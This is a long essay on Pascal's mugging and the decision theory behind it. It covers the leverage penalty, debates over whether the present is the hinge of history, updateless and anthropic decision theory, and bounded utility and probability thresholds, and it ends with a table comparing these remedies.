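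The argument does not require confidence that we are simulated. If there is only a 1% chance that F is 10⁻⁶ and otherwise there are no simulations, the expected ratio is about 10⁹, far below 10³¹. The estimate of F is the weakest step. One critic replied that if the far future is 10³⁰ times larger than this century, simulators might devote nearly all their effort to simulating the far future too, and F would be much smaller. Tomasik answers that it seems unreasonable to be confident of this, since long simulations take more resources and most computer processes today are short. But he admits that F could be below 10⁻¹⁵ or close to 1.

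### The class of deluded people

People who think they can affect the whole future might assume that they belong to the large class of people with delusions of importance. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky warns against making this assumption permanent. Someone who starts with a prior of one in a million and dismisses all evidence as a possible delusion can never change their mind, even though only 20 bits of evidence would offset that prior. He calls such a person a Muggle too, because they treat the low prior as exact while questioning everything that could overcome it. By the same reasoning, they should doubt that they are early humans, since early humans are far rarer than the people who might come later.

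The warning is fair when no evidence could take a person out of the reference class. But a comparison with other people can also be ordinary evidence about how often a feeling of importance is right. If 99 of every 100 people who report a historic discovery are wrong, a report alone is only weak evidence for the discovery, and independent checks that most of the mistaken people would fail can add more. The simulation argument is harder to answer with such checks, because a perfect copy would pass every check that the original passes. It still includes a number, 10²⁰ in Yudkowsky's example, that one can dispute and use in a calculation.

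### Whether this is the most influential time

The view from the room shows at most that one is an early human. It doesn't show whether people alive now have more influence than people in the next few thousand years will. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed this question in a 2019 online post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He measures the influence of a time by how much good someone who cares about the long-run future could do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. If later people will have better opportunities or know more, it may be better to save for them. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

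In his post, MacAskill supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. This implies an expected future of at least a million centuries, so he gives this century a one-in-a-million prior of being the most influential. Considering only the first tenth of that period raises the prior to 1 in 100,000. In March 2020 he corrected this, saying that the prior should be 1/n assuming civilisation lasts n centuries, and that he doubts the combined claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future will follow it.

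A later academic version, MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), counts people instead of centuries. By self-sampling, the chance of being among the million most influential of 10²⁴ people is 10⁻¹⁸, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only 10¹⁴ people the chance is 10⁻⁸, and raising it to 10% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. MacAskill puts the ratio from a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance at around 3, and sees no reason to give informal arguments about the future much more weight.

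MacAskill accepts that people often come to believe things with tiny priors, such as the exact order of a shuffled pack. But if the cards come out in perfect order, it is far more likely that nobody shuffled them. He calls a claim "fishy" when some fairly plausible alternative would explain the evidence just as well. For the claim that we live at the most influential time, one alternative is that we have reasoned badly, perhaps because nearby events seem more important than distant ones. Another is that we live in a simulation, since our descendants would be especially likely to simulate a decisive period. MacAskill prefers the more banal explanation that the arguments are weak.

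This comes close to the reasoning that Yudkowsky warns against, but in the 2019 post MacAskill limits how much he doubts the evidence. He supposes that people living in a decisive time would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and that people in about one in 100 other centuries would see such evidence too. The founders of religions, the first industrialists and those who fought the world wars could all have thought their own times decisive. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. His overall estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

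Toby Ord replied in the comments that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, which he thought should not be uniform. Extinction and a permanent "lock-in" of one set of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence prevents a later one. Ord therefore favours something like Laplace's rule of succession. After 2,000 centuries of human history without such an event, the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of one in the next century. Ord prefers to measure time in lives rather than years. Since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, this raises the chance for the coming century to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different prior.

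MacAskill objected that the rule gives odd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first person ever would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person who will ever live, even if we knew that billions would follow. If there will be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential add up to only three quarters, although one of them must be the most influential. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting with the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord replied that the rule is meant for events that rule out later ones, not for records like strength. He also thought it suspicious that MacAskill's prior assigns almost no probability to extinction in the next century. But he conceded a problem with his own prior, which gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that no such event would have happened by now.

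*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) mainly criticizes an error in averaging. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, not one divided by the expected value of N. Small possible populations mostly determine the first quantity, while large ones mostly determine the second. For example, a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last would add 0.1/7,700 to the expected value of 1/N. That contribution alone is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 13 orders of magnitude more than 10⁻¹⁸.

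MacAskill can answer that his claim includes the enormous future, and Mogensen's correction does not make that combination any more probable. Mogensen thinks this is the wrong claim to test. If we knew that an enormous future would follow, preventing extinction would not be urgent, but people who call our time the hinge of history usually mean that our survival is in doubt. Mogensen's version requires only that the expected future population be enormous.

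This change weakens the leverage penalty as well. A generation that could have had 10²⁴ successors but dies out is not in a rare position among actual people, so self-sampling does not lower the probability of being in it. The penalty returns when the agent estimates its chance of success, because success would put it among the first few of 10²⁴ people.

The table applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to each prior. Ord's figures concern a decisive event in the coming century rather than a person's rank, but the results still show how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

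| Prior | Before the evidence | After a likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, top million of 10²⁴ people | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| MacAskill, one century in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Mogensen, 10% chance of being the last generation | 0.0013% | 0.13% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| Ord, counting lives | 5% | 84% |

MacAskill has since changed his mind about the evidence. By 2025 he believed humanity was entering one of the most critical periods in its history. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took seriously the prospect of human-level artificial intelligence within three to five years, followed by very rapid technological change. He and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse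 decisions in quick succession.

Raising MacAskill's 2019 estimate of 0.1% to 1% to even odds would take only about 7 to 10 bits of evidence, which a few years of surprising progress might provide. Starting from a prior of 10⁻¹⁸, it would take about 60 bits. But MacAskill had already allowed, in his exchange with Ord, that models in which early generations are distinctive could outweigh his uniform prior, so he was never as hard to persuade as a prior of 10⁻¹⁸ suggests.

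Living in a decisive period doesn't necessarily let a particular person do an unusual amount of good. MacAskill and Mia Taylor make this point about AI in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an essay published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation. If powerful AI arrives soon, more may be decided in the next few years, but people will also have less time to learn how to influence the outcome.

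## Choosing a policy before knowing who one is

The leverage penalty depends on an agent asking who it probably is, since few people can control the fates of many others. Some decision theories skip this step. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe. It picks the policy with the best expected results under its prior and follows it whatever it observes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits the theory to Wei Dai.

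Counterfactual mugging shows how this differs from ordinary updating. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives it $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that updates will refuse. An updateless agent will still pay, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

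The agent has to choose its whole policy at once. Suppose it sees how a coin landed and picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have picked the same amount after the other result. Under an early version of the theory, the agent chose its response to each result separately and could settle on $10. An agent that chooses both responses together always gets $20.

### Adding up the results for every copy

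*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) applies this approach to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

On Sunday, Beauty can work out the highest price she would want her later selves to pay. If the price is x and she adds up her gains and losses across her wakings, tails brings 2 × (1 − x) and heads brings −x. The average is 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she instead averages over her wakings, tails brings only 1 − x and the limit is £1/2.

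A self-indicator would behave as in the first case and a self-sampler as in the second, but Armstrong gets both results without assigning probabilities to which waking this is. Beauty behaves differently in the two cases because she values different things. An agent with linear utility adds up lives, so its best policy matches a self-indicator's.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a more general result by Piccione and Rubinstein for cases in which the agent's choice is linked to the rest of the world only through exact copies of the agent. In these cases, beliefs like the self-indicator's always permit the policy that the agent would have chosen in advance, even if the agent considers only what its own action causes. The leverage penalty came from self-sampling, so an agent with linear utility that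 chooses a policy can't justify the penalty in the same way.

### One copy among 3↑↑↑3

Mennen uses this point against the penalty in the same 2017 essay as his side bet. He imagines a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man approaches one copy and explains his powers but offers no solid evidence. If that copy declines to pay five dollars, the Matrix Lord kills all the others. None of the others ever meets or hallucinates anything similar.

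The story is extremely improbable, but its probability contains no factor of 1/3↑↑↑3. Whichever copy the Lord approaches will follow the policy that all the copies share, so the agent does not have to assume that it is the one approached. If the story takes 400 bits to describe, a policy of paying saves about 10⁻¹²⁰ × 3↑↑↑3 lives in expectation.

Someone who meets a mugger could treat that as overwhelming evidence against this world, since almost nobody in it meets one. Mennen replies that this makes no difference, because the agent evaluates the policy before it has the evidence.

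### Counting the impostors

A commenter pointed out that the policy also applies to copies who meet ordinary liars. Let N be the number of copies in a large world and q the share of them who meet an impostor. Let c be the cost of each payment, measured in lives, and e the probability that a world of this size contains a real offer on which nearly all the copies' lives depend. A policy of paying then saves e × N lives in expectation and costs q × N × c lives. Both amounts grow in proportion to N, so the agent should pay only if

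e > q × c.

Mennen restated the objection in 2018, supposing that about one copy in ten billion would meet an impostor, which makes q 10⁻¹⁰. If c is a thousandth of a life, as before, q × c is 10⁻¹³. An agent that puts e at 10⁻²⁰ will refuse because e is smaller than q × c, whether N is a googol or 3↑↑↑3.

This agent can believe that it lives among 3↑↑↑3 people, and it gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one of them holding the fates of the rest. It still thinks the man in front of it is almost certainly lying, because it expects q × N/e impostors for each honest Lord. The factor of 1/N is back, but it now depends on there being that many impostors. The self-indicator who paid in the earlier example had assumed that every large world contained a true offer, which makes e equal to one.

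Evidence matters because fewer impostors could produce some kinds of it than others. The table uses 10⁻¹⁰ for the mugger's bare word and invented figures for the other two cases. In each row, e is the probability of a real offer that comes with the same evidence.

| Evidence | Share of copies who meet a false version (q) | The agent pays if e is above |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger's bare word | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
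| A torn sky | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Something even harder to fake | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²³ |

The commenter thought that a torn sky might well be enough to make the agent pay. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a reason to doubt this. A universe with enough computing power for a googolplex lives could also contain many Lords who tear the sky for fun or to test their software. If the number of people they fool also grows in proportion to N, then q can't fall below the share of copies who meet such a Lord, no matter how impressive the display is.

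### Mennen's larger worlds

Mennen conceded that the commenter seemed to be right, and his 2018 follow-up tries to answer the objection with a larger world of M² copies, where M is 3↑↑↑3. In this world, M of the copies each meet a real Lord with power over M others, and nobody meets an impostor. Paying there saves about M × M = M² lives, whereas the impostors in a world of M copies cost only q × M × c. Specifying M² takes only a few more bits than specifying M, so the lower prior hardly matters compared with the extra factor of M.

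A defender of refusal can answer that a world of M² copies with the usual impostors and no Lords is much more probable, and that paying there loses q × M² × c lives. Mennen then proposes a world of M³ copies, M² of whom meet real Lords, and the exchange can continue forever. He compares the question of whether the agent should pay to whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. The sum in the mugging is even less settled, because each new term is vastly larger than the one before.

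The gains from paying add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so the total depends on the order of addition. If e is below q × c at every size, comparing worlds of the same size favours refusal, but setting the losses in each world against the gains in the next larger one favours paying. Comparing equal sizes may be the more sensible convention, but the expected value rule does not require it.

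Self-indication does not help, because it gives no definite probabilities when the expected population is infinite. Given a suitable reference class, self-sampling can still put the chance that the mugger is honest at about 1/3↑↑↑3. But Mennen argues that self-sampling is the wrong rule for someone with linear utility, for the same reason that Beauty should pay up to £2/3.

He concludes that the leverage prior does not make expected utility converge, and adds that we should assign some probability to an infinite population. He therefore considers linear utility incompatible with any coherent preferences.

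Armstrong says his theory can handle infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded or if the agent has finitely many options. Only bounded utilities help here, because an agent with linear utility can't compare paying with refusing, even though those are its only two options.

### Sharing out a fixed amount of importance

Mennen finds linear utility much more defensible if the universe has a finite measure, like Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid". Each experience would then matter in proportion to its share of the fixed total. As long as there is a limit to how intense an experience can be, the value of the whole universe is bounded, so every expected value converges.

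In his example, an agent thinks that its own share is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A mugger claims power over minds whose combined share is 3↑↑↑3 times the agent's. Since all the shares add up to one, the mugger's claim can be true only if the agent's share is at most 1/3↑↑↑3, far smaller than it thought. Even then, the mugger can control at most the whole universe, which has a share of one. If the agent is right about its own share, it loses 10⁻¹⁰³ on this scale by giving up a thousandth of a life. It should therefore refuse if it gives the mugger's story a probability below 10⁻¹⁰³, as it would if the story took 400 bits to describe.

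Mennen does not adopt this view. He sees no strong reason to think that such a measure physically exists, and thinks nobody should be certain that it does. He also asks why, if the measure only describes the agent's preferences, anyone should care more about an experience in one part of the universe than about the same experience elsewhere.

### Christiano's mistaken believers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument similar to the impostor reply in the 2022 discussion of his post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, which argues that such utilities conflict with conventional decision theory. He thinks people could come to believe that 3↑↑↑3 potential lives depend on a few pivotal events, by the same kind of reasoning that leads some people to believe this about 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But a universe that large would plausibly also contain about 3↑↑↑3 "dreamers" who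 are wrong either about the pivotal events or about taking part in them. If all of them made sacrifices because of this belief, their total losses would be comparable to the stakes.

This helps with the physicists whose equations allow a googolplex descendants. Suppose one descendant in a million will have the same experiences as the physicists, and the policy is that everyone with those experiences gives up a hundredth of a life's welfare to help humanity survive. If humanity survives, these descendants together lose the equivalent of 10⁻⁸ googolplex lives. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if the real early humans' sacrifice raises the chance of survival by more than about one in 100 million. An increase of one in 1,000 would easily justify the loss, but an increase of one in a trillion would not, even though a trillionth of a googolplex is still an enormous number of lives.

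The physicists can accept both the equations and the future they allow without believing that humanity is almost certain to die out. The slightest effect on survival also doesn't outweigh everything else, as it seemed to under self-indication when the dreamers were left out. Christiano concludes that a pivotal event should dominate the calculation only when there is normal evidence that the present is pivotal. He notes that this requires much weaker assumptions than a strong leverage penalty.

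Christiano limits the argument to utilities that are very large but bounded, and he agrees with Mennen that unbounded utilities defeat such reasoning. He also doubts that a leverage penalty could help when comparing whole universes. If one decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations making linked decisions about what to eat. Even choosing a sandwich would then have enormous stakes, although nobody would have unusual power.

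The combined prior can cover the sandwich case if its N counts a policy's effects across all the copies, but the agent then has to divide the probability of the whole world by N. An astronomer who found evidence of 3↑↑↑3 copies of herself would have to reject it, even if none of the copies could affect any of the others. She could accept it under Hanson's narrower penalty.

### Stakes without agents

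Both the impostor reply and Christiano's argument require the number of mistaken agents to grow in proportion to the value at stake. Christiano says this link between moral value and agency is not obvious but at least feels plausible. It clearly fails in some possible worlds, such as one containing one person and N pigs that each matter as much as a person. In that world, a policy of paying to save the pigs gains e × N lives for one payment, so a large enough N always justifies it.

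The link does not have to hold in every world, however, because the agent adds up the results of its policy over all worlds. Suppose a fraction r of the probability given to worlds with room for N pigs belongs to worlds that contain N copies of the agent instead. Impostors in those worlds cause the loss of r × q × N × c lives, so N cancels again and the agent refuses if e is below r × q × c. With the earlier figures, the agent refuses as long as r is above one in ten million.

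Tomasik makes a similar point about a mugger who specifies that none of his victims will ever think they are being mugged. He argues that there should still be many more people who meet false muggers across the whole multiverse. He also avoids having to decide who counts as a person by defining a copy as any physical structure whose high-level decisions exactly mirror one's own, even if it shares one's sensory inputs only briefly.

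This defence requires that whatever could produce the value could also have produced agents. That is reasonable for pigs and paperclips, which take up matter or computing power that could have gone into minds like the agent's. It is much less reasonable for a single small mind whose suffering could matter without limit, because making that suffering matter more would not create room for more impostors or dreamers.

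## Changing the values or the decision rule instead

The penalties do not apply to a small mind whose suffering could matter without limit, because the vast stakes come from how the agent values that suffering. Such cases strengthen the earlier objection that an agent whose utilities lead it to absurd choices should revise those utilities rather than its probabilities.

Defenders of the leverage penalty can reply that Hanson's argument is about the world. That seems right, but the argument supports a penalty only on unusual power, not on every world that contains 3↑↑↑3 people. Christiano wrote in 2022 that some such universes seem to him only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own. An agent that extends the penalty to these universes to make its expected values converge is fitting its beliefs to its utilities, which the dogmatist does openly.

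### Refusal as a sign of bounded utility

Mennen (2017) argues that people who refuse the mugger no matter the stakes have bounded utility, a scale of value with a ceiling. If utility is unbounded, then for any sacrifice and any probability above zero, some prize is good enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Someone who would refuse the gamble at some fixed probability, whatever the prize, therefore has bounded utility by definition.

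A defender of the penalty can answer that the probability in the mugging isn't fixed, but falls as the promised payoff grows. Mennen takes Yudkowsky's unease about paying after the sky opens as an admission that his utility is bounded, because if it were linear, paying would clearly be worth it. The unease might instead be distrust of the calculation, which is closer to how Yudkowsky describes it.

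Another of Mennen's examples involves no tiny probabilities. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would call it crazy. No prior can explain that reaction, because the example fixes the probabilities.

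The example is evidence against linear utility, but it doesn't show that utility has a ceiling. An agent that valued a population by the number of digits in its size would also refuse the gamble, since a 10% chance of a value of about 102 is worth much less than a certain value of 100. Its utility would still be unbounded, and a mugger who offered 3↑↑↑3 lives would still win.

One of Mennen's commenters argues that the foundations of expected utility theory already require a ceiling on utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximised expected utility, but their theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Savage's theorem also covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and its utility functions are always bounded.

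Roughly, one of Savage's axioms requires that if an agent prefers one gamble to every possible outcome of a second, it must not prefer the second gamble to the first. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility can choose between two independent St Petersburg games, the second with slightly larger prizes. The agent prefers the first game to any finite prize the second could pay, so the axiom forbids it from preferring the second game, even though the second is plainly better. The agent could drop the axiom, but then nothing guarantees that its utility function applies to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis faces such a gamble whenever it acts, and de Blanc's theorems apply in the same setting.

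### What a ceiling costs

A simple bounded function values N lives at K × N/(N + K). While N is far below K, each life counts almost fully, and no number of lives is worth more than K. If K is 10⁹⁰ and the mugger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, his offer of 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth 10⁻³⁰ of a life. But an agent that gave the story a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, as Bostrom's Pascal did, would keep its five dollars only if K were below about 10¹³.

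Above the ceiling, the agent hardly cares how many people there are. With K at 10¹³, a future of 10⁸⁰ lives is only one part in ten million better than a future of 10²⁰, so the agent would not accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to multiply the population by 10⁶⁰.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling on value can have strange results at ordinary probabilities. Suppose the value of 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already close to the ceiling. In one gamble, an agent gets 10¹⁰ happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. In a second gamble, the agent gets 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the extra years add less value than the extra second removes, the agent has to prefer the first gamble.

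A ceiling on utility also makes choices depend on welfare in places that nobody can affect. In the online discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one participant suggests setting utility equal to the arctangent of total welfare, which cannot exceed about 1.57. If nothing else exists, an agent with this utility function prefers a certain gain of one unit of welfare (expected utility 0.79) to a 40% chance of an enormous gain (0.63). If distant galaxies already contain five units of welfare, the agent prefers the gamble (1.45) to the certain gain (1.41). Another participant takes this as a reason to reject the function.

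A bounded agent can also become preoccupied with unlikely hypotheses. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to conceal a terrible past. If the past was as good as it seems, the world's value is already close to its upper bound, and further benefits add very little. The agent may therefore choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, over one that would almost certainly help everyone alive.

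### Reasons to keep linear utility

The simplest argument for linear utility is that a good life is no less good because there are many others. Mennen also considers an argument from scale. If we can affect only a tiny part of everything that exists, then even a curved utility function is nearly straight over the range of our choices, just as a short stretch of a large circle looks straight. Saving 20,000 birds is then worth about ten times as much as saving 2,000. He is sympathetic to this argument but notes that it makes utility nearly linear only for small changes, and the mugger claims to offer an enormous one.

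Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, gives a stronger argument based on what each person stands to gain. For example, one plan might be certain to create 1,000 happy people, chosen at random from a billion possible people. Another might have a one-in-a-million chance of creating all billion, and otherwise create nobody. Under both plans, each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of a happy life. If plans that give everyone the same prospects are equally good, an agent should be indifferent between these two. The argument works for any probability, so it implies that an agent should accept arbitrarily long odds for enough lives.

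Tarsney is not persuaded, because when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the principle about individual prospects can conflict with the much weaker principle that one plan is better than another if all its possible outcomes are better. He notes that Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds the same kind of conflict in two related arguments.

Tarsney also offers a counterexample. In it, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in 50 years, and humanity can build only one of two spaceships. Two rival theories are equally likely. Under the first, the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and under the second, we are almost certainly alone. The first ship will work only if the first theory is true, and the second ship only if the second is. The choice makes no difference to any individual's prospects. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second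 ship, because intelligent life will then very probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true. If he is right, what happens in distant galaxies can properly affect a choice, which weakens one of the objections to a ceiling.

### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction from three assumptions. The first is that utility is unbounded, meaning that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that an even chance of the next one (and otherwise nothing) is better than the present one for certain. The second is that no option is better than itself, and the third is that replacing every prize in a gamble with something better improves the gamble. The proof does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility, or even that it can compare every pair of options.

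An agent has a gamble that could save 0, 1, 3, 9 or more lives, where each prize above 1 is three times the previous one. The agent replaces each prize with a 50% chance of the next one.

| Lives saved | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Even chance of 0 or 27 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better. But it is identical to the gamble the agent started with, which has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving one person, a 1/8 chance of saving three, and so on.

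If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker assumption produces a contradiction. Suppose a gamble gains 1 life with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, gains 9 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the agent pairs each gain with the next loss, every pair is bad on balance. If it sets the first gain aside and pairs each loss with the next gain, the first gain is good and so is every pair on balance. The gamble therefore seems both worse and better than doing nothing.

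*Evaluating the Infinite* keeps unbounded utility by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. The St Petersburg game then has a definite infinite value, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. But any chance, however small, of a sufficiently large infinite prize is worth more than the game. Christiano argues that extending the number system does not remove his contradictions. Extending it also would not make an agent refuse the mugger, since a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is still worth more than five dollars.

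In the discussion under *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned a different assumption of Christiano's proof, that an agent has preferences over gambles that combine infinitely many possibilities. He suggested that a sound prior might make long St Petersburg games less likely than their short descriptions imply, so that no reasonable state of belief would contain one. He was unsure how to construct such a prior, and did not much like the idea of dividing probabilities by 3↑↑↑3 by hand. Another commenter accepted unbounded utility as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. Beliefs that meet this condition can still meet it after the agent learns something or combines finitely many of them.

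Christiano replied that a penalty cannot remove a contradiction that also appears in thought experiments. Someone who finds that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A has discovered that something is wrong with their preferences, even if they then learn that B can never happen. Similarly, a person who would accept a 1% risk to double the size of the world is probably not relying on a hidden proof that some gambles are impossible.

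He also thinks our actual beliefs resemble a St Petersburg game. He gives at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could compute while using up almost no resources, which would let it support over 10¹⁰⁰ times as many lives as he might have expected. Perhaps there is a 20% chance that the universe extends vastly further than we can reach. Each possibility seems to dominate the calculation until you consider a larger one, so a person can justify almost any conclusion by choosing which possibilities to compare.

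Soares called this a good point and shifted his view a little. But he suspected that physics might rule out the largest possibilities, for instance because errors would build up in a computer that ran for so long. He also doubted that whole universes are "outcomes" in the way that coming home with milk is. He compared the St Petersburg game to a copy of a person that is physically identical but has no experiences, and suggested that we may eventually be able to explain why it makes no sense to ask someone to imagine either.

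Soares seems to be right that an agent with the combined prior is consistent about every gamble it can believe in. Christiano objects that the agent has no coherent ranking for other gambles that are easy to describe. His solution is to let value increase almost in proportion to the number of flourishing people within a universe, but hardly at all with the size of the universe. A universe of 10³⁰ people might matter to him twice as much as an equally simple one of 10²⁰, or only very slightly more, but not 10¹⁰ times as much. Each person in the larger universe then counts for far less, which many people will find as hard to accept as a ceiling on value.

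### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could keep its beliefs and its linear values but ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a 1714 letter. The agent would then refuse the mugger if his story is improbable enough, but nobody has a good reason for choosing one threshold over another.

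The verdict can also depend on how one describes the risk. A 1% risk of extinction per century is a risk of about one in five billion per minute. An agent with a threshold of one in a billion would act on the risk per century but ignore the risk per minute. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, recommends judging the total risk of a policy. People do this with seatbelts, since one drive without a seatbelt is unlikely to be fatal but a lifetime of such drives is more dangerous. This helps with repeated risks, but the agent still has to decide how broad its policies are. For example, the chance that at least one extravagant promise in history is genuine might exceed the threshold even if the chance that this mugger is honest does not.

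Sometimes every outcome's probability is below the threshold. A shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and an agent cannot ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider "tail discounting", which sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a small total probability and uses them only to break ties. Even then, an agent could prefer a chance of creating one life to a chance of creating 10⁸⁰, just because the first probability is slightly above the threshold and the second slightly below. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise version of the rule leads either to similarly fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.

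Tarsney adds that most real decisions involve small differences between substantial probabilities. Someone who works to prevent extinction might raise humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 50% plus 10⁻²⁰. Survival and extinction are both probable enough that tail discounting ignores neither. If 10⁸⁰ lives are at stake, the work still saves 10⁶⁰ lives in expectation.

A rule that also ignored small differences would lead to cycles. Suppose an agent always prefers adding one life in every possible case to avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of losing any number of lives. Suppose also that there are a million equally likely cases, each with a large population. Each step adds one life in every case and removes a million lives from one case, a different one each time. The agent considers every step an improvement, but after a million steps each case has gained and lost a million lives, so the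 agent is back where it started.

### The price of each way out

Beckstead and Thomas combine these problems in a story about a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to exchange the man's ticket for one with ten times as many years but a 0.1% lower probability of working. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10^50,000 more years, and he dies that night.

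If the man accepts every trade, he is reckless. A leverage penalty does not prevent this, because he knows the odds. An agent with the simple bounded function and a ceiling of 10¹⁰ years would stop after 13 trades, with a 98.7% chance of 10¹³ years. It would then refuse a longer life, however long, if the probability were 0.1% lower, which makes it timid. Tail discounting with a threshold of 10⁻²⁰ would let the man make about 46,000 trades before refusing one, so it would hardly protect him. He could also deny that a series of improvements ends in something better, but then his preferences would not be transitive.

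Recklessness has other drawbacks. A reckless agent would exchange the winnings from a St Petersburg game, however large, for a ticket to another one. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. A convergent prior avoids these consequences in practice by giving such games and payoffs a probability of zero.

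Philosophers disagree about which drawbacks to accept. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding recklessness brings severe problems, including rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of these arguments affect only the less plausible moderate theories, and that the others affect reckless agents too. Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes, including any bounded utility function that increases with value. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) proposes setting formal theory aside when values become huge. A person can do that, but an agent that acts by calculating expected values needs another rule.

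The table compares four remedies, assuming that the mugger's story takes 400 more bits to describe than the ordinary explanation. Strong evidence means a likelihood ratio of a billion. The leverage penalty includes a complexity penalty, and the speed prior counts 10²⁵ computing steps for each life. The last two columns use only a complexity penalty, one with a ceiling of 10⁹⁰ lives and the other with a probability threshold of 10⁻²⁰.

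| Case | Leverage penalty | Speed prior | Bounded utility | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim of 3↑↑↑3 lives | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same claim with strong evidence | Refuses; a larger promise never helps | Refuses; a larger promise never helps | Refuses, but pays after about 90 bits | Refuses, but pays almost any price after about 332 bits |
| A future of 10⁸⁰ lives | Full value if nodes share the weight; about 10¹¹ expected lives if people do | A modest penalty that grows with the universe's lifetime | Almost full value | Full value if survival is likely enough |
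| A simple theory implying a googolplex of lives | Rejects the theory if nodes share the weight; expects early extinction if people do | Almost certain that the lives will never exist | Accepts the theory and values the future at 10⁹⁰ lives | Accepts the theory and lets that future outweigh everything else |
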